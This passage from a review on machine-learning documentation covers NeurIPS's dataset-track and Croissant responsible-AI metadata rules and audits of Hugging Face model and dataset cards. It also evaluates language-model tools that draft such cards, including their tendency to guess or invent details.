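Mothilal and colleagues propose writing an assumption as the premise of an argument, together with the target it is supposed to support. They try this on a report about PaLM 2, a language model from Google. A question from *CrowdWorkSheets* had asked whether the developers gave priority to certain groups of annotators, and the developers answered "No". If their target was to hire annotators inclusively, that one word rests on at least three assumptions:

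- **Understanding the target:** they know what an inclusive group of annotators is.
- **Choosing the action:** doing nothing is better than deliberately raising or lowering a group's share.
- **Reaching the target:** hiring will turn out inclusive if nobody sets priorities.

Anyone with the annotators' details could check the last of these by counting. The historian could treat her own data in the same way. She could go beyond the description "I used twelve city dailies" and argue that twelve city dailies are enough to count the country's protests because they reported most of them. A search of village papers could prove that argument wrong.

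The format gives writers more help than an instruction to list their assumptions, but Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help writers find assumptions they have never noticed. They proposed the format based on the interviews and did not test whether people who use it reason better or change their plans.

### Testing whether the research improves

Neither experiment measured whether documentation leads to better research. Boyd's engineers made a plan but did not carry it out, and the contradictions corrected in the DocML study show only how well people checked a document against its code.

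A direct test would need a result that someone can judge. Researchers could give many people the same scanned newspapers, with copies of agency telegrams scattered through them, and ask for a classifier of protest reports. Half would write reflexive entries as they worked, and half would spend the same time on plain entries, so that extra time could not explain a difference. A reviewer who did not know each participant's group would check for leakage in the code and for claims the data did not support.

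If 40% of people who wrote plain entries let copies leak into the test set, and reflexive entries cut that to 20%, the test would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Alejandro's suggestion of comparing decisions before and after a reflexive exercise would take fewer people. But people may change a plan just because they look at it a second time, so that design also needs a comparison group.

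A researcher who notices and reflects more may still be unable to change a project. One of Boyd's participants said it was important "to be able to raise your voice without losing your job". Several others wanted to consult a company's lawyers or an independent board. Boyd suggests making attention to ethical issues part of engineers' job descriptions and rewarding it with good reviews, raises and promotions.

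## The NeurIPS datasets track: documentation as a condition of publication

The main reward for academic researchers is publication, and a conference can refuse papers that lack documentation. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest in machine learning. In 2021 its organisers opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, partly because researchers were using datasets as benchmarks for purposes outside their original scope. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) reports that the track received 484 papers in 2021 and 987 in 2023. It accepted about a third of them, so researchers have good reason to follow its rules.

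### From recommended datasheets to a required file

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, trace the track's rules up to 2025, and the conference's own guidelines cover 2026.

| Year | What the organisers added |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Authors must submit documentation, a link to the data, a licence, and plans for hosting and maintenance. The organisers recommend established forms such as datasheets. |
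| 2022 | Authors must name a valid licence and supply structured metadata, a description of the data that programs can read. |
| 2023 | Authors must disclose any use of large language models. |
| 2025 | Authors must supply the metadata in the Croissant format. |
| 2026 | Authors must answer questions on limitations, bias, social impact and similar topics in the Croissant file. |

NeurIPS emphasised, when it explained the 2025 rule, that standard files make datasets easier to find and load, and that programs can check the files automatically. This helps users and reviewers but does little to make authors reconsider their choices. The 2026 rule comes closer to making them do so.

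### What a Croissant file holds

*Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes four parts of a Croissant file: general facts such as the dataset's name, creators and licence; a list of the files; the structure of the records; and details for machine learning, such as which records are for training and which are for testing.

Their example describes a sample of hospital records. For the table of admissions, the Croissant file gives a location and a checksum, a code that changes if anyone alters the table. It also lists the columns and their types: patient numbers are whole numbers, and admission times are dates with times. A program can then load the table without custom code. For the newspaper study, the same part of the file would record that the column "label" contains text, but not that the students disagreed about strikes.

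MLCommons, the consortium behind Croissant, added 20 entries on how people made a dataset and what it might do. In the *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), MLCommons hopes that filling them in will encourage creators to reflect. The entry on the analysis of annotations is best suited to this, because creators can use it to discuss systematic disagreement between social groups and how the final labels relate to individual ratings. For example, someone who combined the Wikipedia toxicity ratings by majority vote could report that the labels usually followed the men's view.

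Nineteen of the 20 entries take text (the other takes dates), and the text can be wrong for the entry. One entry is for the type of data collection, with suggested values such as "Surveys" and "Web Scraping". In MLCommons' own example, a set of satellite images of burnt land, this entry contains "The dataset comprises 804 512x512 scenes", which is the size of the dataset. A program that only checked whether the entry was empty would accept this.

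Al Attrach and colleagues say that Croissant does not describe how people collected the data, and that researchers still need datasheets. The core format does leave out collection. The added entries cover it, but an author can fill them in very briefly. In the hospital example, the whole entry on limitations is "Demo subset; not for clinical decisions".

### The eight answers required in 2026

For 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and widened its scope to the study of evaluation itself. An early version of that year's guidelines from NeurIPS listed all 20 of the added entries, for authors to complete where relevant. In the final version, NeurIPS requires eight:

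| Entry | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses to avoid |
| Biases | Which groups or situations the data over- or under-represent, and how this may affect a model |
| Personal or sensitive information | Details such as age, health or religion |
| Use cases | What concept the data measure, the evidence for this, and the uses for which there is no evidence |
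| Social impact | Benefits, risks of misuse, and steps taken to reduce them |
| Synthetic data | Whether a program generated any of the data |
| Source datasets | Links to any datasets from which this one derives |
| Provenance | How people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled the data |

The entry on use cases is an important addition because NeurIPS turned it into a question about construct validity, which authors are not asked directly in either the published datasheet or the REFORMS template. MLCommons had intended the entry for uses such as training and testing. The historian would have to answer that her labels measure reports of protests rather than the protests themselves.

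The shorter list has no separate entries for annotators' demographics, their disagreements or the maintenance plan. Authors can discuss labelling under provenance, where NeurIPS asks for agreement scores if available. But readers learn much less from "kappa 0.56" than from an account of who disagreed about which strikes.

NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool for completing the file, goes further than the table. Its instructions begin with "every dataset reflects choices" and suggest that authors describe any skew among their annotators in concrete terms. They also cover how authors paid crowdworkers, information the Syrian annotators had wanted in their own companies' records. Authors who write the file by hand may never see these instructions.

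The rule came late for most of the first authors it affected. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced it in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* on 4 May, two days before full papers were due. The guidelines had mentioned the entries earlier that spring, but most authors had presumably collected their data by then. They could still describe a gap in the data but had little time to fill it. People planning a dataset for a later conference can read the questions before they start, as Gebru and colleagues intended for datasheets.

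Vanschoren and colleagues say reviewers will flag submissions without the new answers, and under the guidelines a missing answer may be grounds for rejection. NeurIPS also provides a program for checking files, which it used in 2025 to test whether a file was technically valid and whether the records would load. For 2026 it added a check that the required responsible-AI entries are present, but an author can pass this check without having thought about them.

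### Reflexive content without a field

Suppose the Sofia company had submitted its photographs of five "ethnicities". The provenance entry would give the five categories and the instructions to workers, and the biases entry might report how many faces belonged to each category. There is no entry for the founder's doubts about the categories, for who could have changed them, for alternatives that authors rejected, or for a finding that would make authors reverse a decision. The editor's instructions mention the "full chain of decisions and actions", but they cover only what people did and who did it, not why.

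Authors can put any of this in the text boxes, but they may hesitate because the people who read their doubts also decide whether to accept the paper. NeurIPS acknowledges this fear in its general checklist and promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

Full documentation can also conflict with anonymous review. In the 2026 call for papers, NeurIPS made double-blind review the default, so authors must hide their identities. But under the editor's instructions, they should also report the affiliations, language background and location of the people who made the dataset. An author who labelled the data herself could reveal her identity by answering fully. She can request single-blind review if the dataset can't be anonymous, or save the details for the published version, but then reviewers can't question them.

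### Do the rules explain what authors report?

Researchers were counting such omissions before the track existed. In *Garbage in, garbage out?* (2020), Geiger and colleagues examined papers that used machine learning to classify tweets. They checked what each paper reported about its human labels, such as who the labellers were, how they were trained, and whether several people labelled the same items. The papers differed widely in what they reported. A 2021 follow-up extended the work to other disciplines.

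*On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) compared 232 NeurIPS dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 with 4,041 papers published between 2015 and mid-2023 in *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, journals that publish descriptions of scientific datasets. A language model extracted the relevant information from each paper, and a second model decided whether that information was present.

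| What the paper reports | Data journals | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalisation | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Social concerns, for data about people | 12.35% | 58.36% |
| Plans for maintenance | 0.42% | 53.88% |
| Who the people in the data are | 64.15% | 37.6% |
| Who collected the data | 3.91% | 2.59% |
| Who labelled the data | 3.56% | 2.20% |

The researchers checked about 1% of their sample by hand and found that the models had been right about limits and social concerns in 95% of cases. A 5% error rate could change the journals' 8% considerably, but it could not produce a gap of 57 percentage points. The gap is therefore real, although the study counted even brief mentions of a limit.

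Giner-Miguelez and colleagues conclude that submission guidelines strongly influence documentation. This is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it because the two groups of papers also differ in other ways. Machine learning researchers routinely study generalisation, while many of the journal papers described soils or gene sequences, and only 9% reported testing a model. About 91% of the NeurIPS papers also came with separate documentation, which Giner-Miguelez and colleagues merged with the paper before searching it. Some of that documentation probably exists because the track recommended it, but it also gave the models more text to search for limits.

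Neither journal had NeurIPS's rules, yet limits appeared in 12.37% of papers in *Scientific Data* and only 0.68% of those in *Data in Brief*. Across both journals, the share rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.35% in 2022. There is no earlier NeurIPS figure to compare with 65%, because the track and its first rules began together.

The 2026 rule offers a better opportunity. Researchers could measure the same thing before and after it, both at NeurIPS and at a conference without such a rule. Winata and colleagues name two candidates, ICML and ICLR, which require neither a datasheet nor a checklist for datasets. The estimated effect would be

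(NeurIPS after − NeurIPS before) − (other conference after − other conference before)

If the share of papers stating limits rose from 65% to 80% at NeurIPS and from 30% to 36% at the comparison conference, the estimated effect of the documentation requirement would be 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points. This estimate assumes that, without the requirement, the share would have changed by the same amount at both conferences.

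Al Attrach and colleagues could retrieve a Croissant file for 426 (85.7%) of the 497 papers accepted in 2025, the first year of the Croissant rule. Of the 71 papers without one, 69 had no public link to a dataset, often because they presented a method or a test procedure. Of the 425 papers with a public link, 423 had a file.

This apparently near-perfect compliance required little effort. Hugging Face, which hosted 321 of the datasets, generates the core of a Croissant file automatically, as do Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse. The count therefore mainly shows that authors put their data on a suitable website. It is not evidence of an increase, since there is no comparable count for 2024.

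### A rubric from archivists

Librarians and archivists have long experience of deciding what to keep and how to describe it. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, turned their principles into a rubric for judging the documentation of machine learning datasets. It has 19 elements in five groups:

- **Scope:** the purpose of the dataset, and a plan that considers how the framing of the problem could introduce bias.
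- **Ethicality and reflexivity:** consent and harm, the creators' expertise, their awareness of context, and the environmental footprint.
- **Data pipeline:** collection, processing and annotation.
- **Data quality:** suitability, representativeness, authenticity, reliability, integrity, and the use of a structured form such as a datasheet.
- **Data management:** whether others can find, access, combine and reuse the data.

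Reviewers pass or fail each element against a minimum standard. If an element passes, they also rate it "none", "partial" or "full" against a standard of excellence.

The researchers tried the rubric on 25 randomly chosen NeurIPS datasets, revising it between rounds. The share of ratings on which the reviewers disagreed fell from 32% in a training round to 25%, 23% and finally 7%. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of a better rubric from that of more experienced reviewers. In the last round the reviewers also read one another's ratings and could change their own, which probably accounts for part of the fall.

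The reviewers disagreed for several reasons. "Reliability" means consistent performance to a computer scientist, but to an archivist it means that a record truthfully represents the facts. One reviewer gave a dataset full marks for reliability because it had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan, which address reliability in the computer scientist's sense. Two reviewers failed another dataset on how easily others could combine it with their own data, because its documentation did not discuss how it would fit into other workflows. The third reviewer gave it full marks because all the relevant information was on GitHub.

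Disagreements about ethics were harder to settle. According to the paper's text, three reviewers rated one dataset "none", "partial" and "full" for its discussion of harm, although the accompanying table gives the third rating as "none", with the comment that the dataset posed no identifiable risk. Clearer definitions can resolve confusion over "reliability", but people who agree on what "harm" means may still disagree about how much an author should say about it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore consider replacing ratings with questions and recommendations, so that disagreement leads to discussion.

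### Thirty datasets and no positionality statement

For the follow-up study, Bhardwaj and colleagues dropped integrity from the rubric, tested the revised rubric on five more datasets, and then applied it to another 30 from 2021 to 2023. The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. All 30 came with an explanation of their purpose and suitability, and 93% of ratings for collection, processing and annotation were passes. None passed on environmental footprint, because nobody had measured it.

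None passed on context awareness either. In the original rubric, this element covers how the creators' perspectives, the assumptions of their field and the historical context shape a dataset, which is close to what Bourdieu wanted researchers to examine. But in the follow-up study, a paper failed if it had no dedicated positionality statement. The historian's reflexive entries contain no such statement, so she would fail too. The zero shows that authors don't write positionality statements, but not how many of them thought about their position or gave reasons for their choices, which reviewers rated under other elements.

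The study also found that, within one conference, the median dataset met 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, while the rules were becoming stricter. The use of structured forms fell from 80% to 50%.

With about ten datasets a year, these falls could easily be due to chance. If 80% and 50% mean eight and five papers out of ten, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35 (calculated for this report). Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no sign of improvement. The new rules in those years mostly concerned licences, file formats and permanent identifiers, so there was little reason to expect authors to write more about ethics or context.

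They propose that NeurIPS appoint dedicated reviewers for dataset documentation and consider their findings when deciding which papers to accept. An evaluation took about an hour once the reviewers had practice. Two reviewers for each of the 987 papers submitted in 2023 would have needed almost 2,000 hours, although not every paper presents a dataset.

### Should documentation earn a score?

Winata and colleagues cite this workload as part of their case for measurable quality standards. They argue that datasheets consist of open questions with no criteria for a good answer, so a vague answer looks as complete as a careful one. Reviewers short of time may then judge a dataset by easily seen numbers, such as its size or language count, although size doesn't determine whether a dataset is adequate for its purpose. Yes-or-no checklists don't solve the problem because they can't show details such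 as the sharing of labelling between people and a language model.

Their alternative, DataRubrics, has ten dimensions, including the source of the data, the annotation, quality checks and originality. A person or a language model can do the scoring. The researchers scored 100 NeurIPS papers by hand and used language models to score papers from several conferences. They say the scores should guide expert reviewers, not replace them.

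The datasheet questions that Winata and colleagues list match an early draft, but their central complaint, that datasheets have no standard for judging an answer, holds for the published version too. They also concede that Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets to make creators reflect, not as an automated test.

The main objection to scoring is that authors will learn to write what earns points. The client who ordered five "ethnicities" supplied exact categories and written instructions, so might score well for annotation guidelines. A language model that reads the documentation can't detect doubts that nobody wrote down. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit could encourage "box ticking instead of genuine reflection". In a small example of this, they mark the social impact question in their paper's NeurIPS checklist "not applicable" because the work presents no dataset,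 although the abstract says they provide their results as one.

Scores are easier to defend for facts than for reasons. A reviewer can check whether authors state what share of their text a language model wrote, and a low score for leaving this out would be fair and useful. Reviewers could disagree about whether the historian's twelve dailies are enough for her claim, so a good reviewer would ask her about the villages instead of giving her three points out of five. Researchers could test the factual part of a rubric by comparing its scores with faults found in the data, such as the duplicate novels in BookCorpus.

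## Cards on Hugging Face: what is left blank and whether language models should fill it in

Unlike NeurIPS, Hugging Face lets anyone publish a model or dataset without review. The site displays each repository's README.md text file as its model card or dataset card. A block at the top holds facts that programs can read, such as the licence and language. Below it, authors can write as much or as little as they like.

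Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face in December 2025 and found that 753,881 of them, about a third, had no card. Some of the existing cards are probably templates that nobody filled in. The two most frequent words in the 1.58 million cards that Bajcsy and Keyrouz analysed were "information" and "needed", and Hugging Face's standard template has "More Information Needed" wherever the author has not yet written anything.

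Liang and colleagues had already reported such gaps in 2024, in an analysis of 32,111 model cards. According to the summary in *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), quality varied widely, and sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 97,500 machine-readable inventories that software compiled from Hugging Face models. These were fairly complete on basic facts about the models but often omitted intended use, ethical considerations and technical limitations.

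### What dataset pages leave out

For *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) read the pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. They took most of their questions from the datasheet and recorded only whether a page contained an answer. They posted the paper in 2025, but it first appeared in a 2023 conference volume. Hugging Face's collection of datasets had already grown almost tenfold since they gathered their data.

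| Information on the page | Hugging Face (of 25) | All four sites (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 23 | 95 |
| Why the creators made the dataset | 16 | 57 |
| Recommended uses | 14 | 62 |
| How the creators acquired the data | 13 | 53 |
| Who cleaned or labelled the data, and their pay | 11 | 11 |
| How they cleaned or labelled it | 8 | 39 |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 4 | 8 |
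| Uses to avoid | 2 | 2 |
| Other ways to clean or label the data | 0 | 2 |
| Likely effects on the people in the data | 0 | 0 |

Information on use was the most complete, and information on collection and processing was the least complete. The row on other ways to clean or label the data comes closest to a record of rejected options, and only two of the 100 pages included any information on it.

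The sites influence what authors report. Of the four sites, only Hugging Face had any information on who processed the data, because its card includes tags for this, though a tag may give little more than "crowdsourced". All 25 Kaggle pages and all 25 OpenML pages had summary statistics, which Hugging Face had no place for. Rondina and colleagues conclude that repository hosts could do a lot to improve documentation.

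In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) scored 6,481 dataset cards on Hugging Face for completeness and found that cards for datasets with crowdsourced labels tended to be less complete (a correlation of −0.38). They suspect this is because nobody coordinates the documentation when so many people do the labelling. Readers therefore tend to learn less about these datasets, even though the annotators' circumstances matter most for them.

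### What the longest model cards leave out

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, studied longer cards. They began with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, 926 of which had a card in English. Only 231 of those cards contained at least 1,000 words. After removing models derived from other models and cards from the same organisation, they had 48 cards left. They sorted the text of each card into the sections that Mitchell and colleagues designed.

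All 48 cards described the model's intended uses, and 45 gave caveats. But 17 gave no reason for the choice of training data, and 29 gave none for the choice of evaluation data, although the template asks for both. Forty-five stated no decision threshold, and 44 had no results for combinations of groups. Long cards for popular models usually mention limits, which dataset pages rarely do. They are much less likely to explain why the data were chosen.

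A limitation stated in a model card may also have little to do with the model. For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues searched model documents on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for passages on ethics. Many passages were word-for-word copies, so the researchers grouped similar ones and read one from each group. Most of the 265 documents they analysed described risks in a model's behaviour, usually briefly. Few suggested how to reduce a risk, and the suggestions were seldom concrete enough to act on. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 60% of 100 Hugging Face model cards mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially.

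### Cards against a draft standard

An AI consortium at NIST, the US standards institute, published a "zero draft" of a documentation standard in September 2025, with one template for datasets and another for models. The consortium drew on workshops and small writing groups, and the draft is meant to go to the International Organization for Standardization.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz compared the headings in Hugging Face cards with those in the templates. A card passed if at least a quarter of one of its headings matched a heading in the template, which they call the lowest bar for compliance. Of 39 cards for the most downloaded or most liked models, 56% passed for the dataset template and 54% for the model template. Of 92 cards for less popular models, 35% passed for each. Even these figures overstate how complete the cards are, since a card could pass with nothing under the heading "Evaluation".

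Bajcsy and Keyrouz also list 28 words from the templates that they report never appear in any card, including "reliability", "robustness" and "responsible". The list more likely reflects a fault in how they processed the text than a real omission, because it also includes "which", "number" and "base", words that are very unlikely to be missing from 1.58 million documents.

They found a weak link between documentation and downloads. Among the less popular models, those whose cards shared more words with the templates tended to have more downloads (a rank correlation of 0.33), but there was no such relationship among the most popular. The correlation doesn't show that better documentation leads people to reuse a model, because a long card will share more words with a template whatever its quality, and large organisations may produce both longer cards and more popular models.

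Bajcsy and Keyrouz want to update the templates regularly to reflect common practice, with people reviewing each change. This could keep a standard current as techniques change, but it could also weaken it. Authors seldom explain their choices, so a template based on what they usually write would probably not include a field for explanations.

### How a program drafts a card

Developers of automatic tools point to the amount of missing documentation. According to Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, people created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025, too many to document by hand. Much of the missing information already exists in papers. Over 90% of the 602 dataset papers collected for *CroissantMiner* stated limitations.

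AdaQE-CG, the system that Zhang, Sattari and colleagues built, drafts a card in four steps:

1. It divides the paper into sections and adds the Hugging Face page as another piece of text.
2. For each field on the card, it begins with a question. A language model picks out the relevant pieces of text and writes an answer from them.
3. The model looks for gaps in the answer and rewrites the question to fill them. It stops when the answer seems complete, when two rounds in a row add little, or after ten rounds.
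4. If a field is still blank, the program finds up to ten similar models or datasets with well-completed cards and composes an entry from theirs.

The program never borrows facts such as the developers' names, but it may borrow intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations. Authors could use these fields to show that they had thought about their own work. A borrowed warning can still be correct. If ten similar face detectors fail on faces in profile, the eleventh probably does too. But unless the card marks the warning as borrowed, readers will assume that somebody tested this model and saw it fail.

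Arda and colleagues use the opposite rule in CroissantMiner, which gives a language model the whole paper and a definition of each of 30 entries in the Croissant format. The model may not use outside knowledge, and must leave an entry empty if the paper doesn't contain the information. The 102 papers that people checked by hand lacked information for an average of 36% of the 20 responsible-AI entries, so a program that completed every entry would have to invent about seven per paper.

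Toma and colleagues' MCGenie writes statements based on a model's paper and the technical files in its repository, and cites the source file for each one. Their other program, MCTidy, only moves the text of an existing card into standard sections. It lost a median of 4.5% of the information, and people had to correct added or misread content in about 10% of subsections, most often those on intended users and ethics.

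### How accurate the drafts are

| Tool or benchmark | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| CroissantMiner | 30 entries from each of 88 papers | Average score of 0.709 out of 1 |
| MetaGAI | Cards from 2,541 papers or, for quality, a sample of 500 | Completeness 0.786 for model cards, 0.702 for dataset cards |
| MCGenie | 48 model cards | 26 cards with no factual error |
| AdaQE-CG | 50 model cards and 50 dataset cards, rated by two groups of people | 3.7 and 3.3 out of 5 for model cards, 3.3 and 2.7 for dataset cards |

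These figures measure different things. CroissantMiner's score includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that 71% of entries were right. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the paper once. Four systems that split the work into several steps scored between 0.57 and 0.65 with the same model. They left 11% to 15% of the documented responsible-AI entries empty, compared with 2.4% for the single reading. Dividing up the work evidently makes it easier to miss an explanation that is scattered across a paper.

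The MetaGAI benchmark defines completeness as

completeness = (fields filled in both the draft and the reference card) / (fields filled in the reference card)

A draft that fills 11 of the 14 fields in a reference card gets a completeness score of 0.786 even if some entries are wrong, so quality is scored separately. Across all ten models tested, completeness was above 0.7 for explicit information such as model details and below 0.5 for ethical considerations and maintenance.

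The top score on MetaGAI calls for some caution because the winning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had selected the evidence for the reference cards. It may have scored well partly because it looked for the same things when writing its own cards. Language models also wrote the reference cards, although two people who checked 100 of them rated them about 4.1 out of 5 on average.

A jury of other language models compared each statement in MCGenie's cards with the files it cited. Most of the 22 faulty cards had one wrong section out of 34. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were guesses, as when MCGenie inferred from a model's name that the model specialised in a language. The comparison also exposed contradictions in the developers' own files. For example, the paper on the language model BLOOM gives a vocabulary of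 250,680, but the model's configuration file gives 250,880. A tool that only reported such conflicts would be useful.

Two language models gave AdaQE-CG's dataset cards an average of about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for cards completed by student annotators. But both groups of human raters preferred the students' cards, which they gave 3.6 and 3.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the human raters cared more about depth of explanation and practical value. The datasets' creators wrote neither set of cards, so the comparison doesn't show how either set would rate against cards written by a careful creator.

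Newer language models have appeared since these tests and would probably raise the scores for extraction. They can't find a sentence that nobody wrote.

### When more context lowers the score

In *Less Is More?* (2026), Gan, Das and colleagues tested whether language models describe a dataset better when they see more of it. Four small models described 252 datasets from London's public data portal, first from the title alone, then with the column headings added, and then with a few rows of data as well. Another language model scored every description from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including clarity, coverage and limitations.

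Adding the headings lowered the average score for all four models, by 0.07 to 0.22 points. Adding rows as well raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.12 points, but every model still scored lower than it had with the title alone. When given the headings, the models listed columns and technical terms and wrote less about what the dataset was for.

But the descriptions with higher scores were not necessarily more accurate. Given only the title "Financial Capability and Child Poverty", one model wrote a fluent description with guessed variables and made-up sources. The judge gave higher scores to such details because it did not check them against the data. The finding is more a warning about scoring than a reason to give a model less information. A researcher who chose between drafts by how well they read might choose the one with the most made-up details.

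### Does automation remove the point of writing?

Gebru and colleagues state in their January 2020 draft that the process of creating a datasheet is "not intended to be automated". They grant that automation is convenient, but it works against their aim of making creators reflect. If a program wrote a perfect datasheet, users would benefit, but the creators would miss the chance to reconsider their work.

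Toma and colleagues reply that writing documentation from scratch is slow and demanding, and that developers often give it low priority. This is a good answer for the 753,881 models without a card, because their developers weren't going to do the reflection that a draft might displace. Writing by hand doesn't guarantee reflection either, since most of the practitioners Heger and colleagues studied put little effort into it.

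A language model can supply the reason for a choice only if somebody recorded it. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) has an example from agent-based modelling, in which researchers simulate the behaviour of many individuals. One question was how data affected each part of the model, and why. Google's Gemini answered, citing the page, that the researchers had let the simulated staff swap roles because the first results differed from real performance data. Gemini could give this reason because the researchers had explained it in their paper.

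MCGenie, which worked without the original cards, had mixed results. The number of cards with no caveats rose from 3 to 12, evidently because some developers had put their warnings only in the original card. But the number with no reason for the choice of evaluation data fell from 29 to 21. Some of the added reasons were probably in the papers but missing from the original cards, while others could be plausible guesses.

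Guesses about a researcher's reasons are hard to detect. A language model given the historian's paper could write that she chose logistic regression because its word weights are easy to interpret. That was one of her reasons, but her department also teaches logistic regression and she tried little else. The language model would leave this out because she would not normally put it in a paper. Readers would see a respectable explanation and have no reason to ask for the rest.

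Developers usually say that a person should check the draft. Zhang, Li and colleagues, for instance, call generated cards preliminary drafts that need human oversight. Checking catches wrong numbers, but the draft may influence the person checking it. Volunteers produced the reference answers for CroissantMiner by correcting a language model's answers. When annotators repeated the work on ten papers with drafts from a different model, the results favoured the model that had written the drafts. Arda and colleagues therefore can't rule out that the drafts influenced the annotators. A historian may likewise accept a drafted sentence about interpretability, whereas she would have had to think of an answer herself if the box had been empty.

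### Software that asks questions

A program can also interview the researcher. *Data Therapist* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for people who know a dataset well and need to explain it to someone designing charts. The user uploads a table and sees ten questions, half taken from the datasheet and half generated by a language model from the data. Each new note from the user leads to five more questions. The tool also checks that each answer addresses its question and doesn't contradict an earlier answer.

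Shin and colleagues recruited two experts each from molecular biology, accounting, political science and usable security. In each pair, one expert spent about 45 minutes with the tool and the other spent the same time with a human interviewer. They report that the tool's notes scored highly for coverage, quality and insight. However, with only one person per method in each field, a difference between two sets of notes could come from the experts as easily as from the method. The study also tested how well experts explain their data, but did not test whether the questions made them reconsider anything.

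Their own example shows how such a tool might lead an expert to claim more than they know. The tool asked how the International Monetary Fund had affected Argentina's position in a dataset. An expert replied that the fund generally forces governments into mass layoffs. The tool rejected this answer because it didn't address Argentina's position in the data, then accepted a second one stating that the fund had influenced that position by imposing austerity. The expert may have believed this all along, but the question presupposed an effect, and asserting one was the easiest way to get an answer accepted. A safer tool would accept "I don't know" and record it.

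The experts brought datasets that already existed, but a tool connected to a researcher's working files could prompt for documentation earlier. The historian's code would show that she had trained a language model and dropped it, but not why. If the tool prompted her for the reason that same afternoon, she could explain it in two sentences, or realise that she should look again at the five extra protest reports before moving on.
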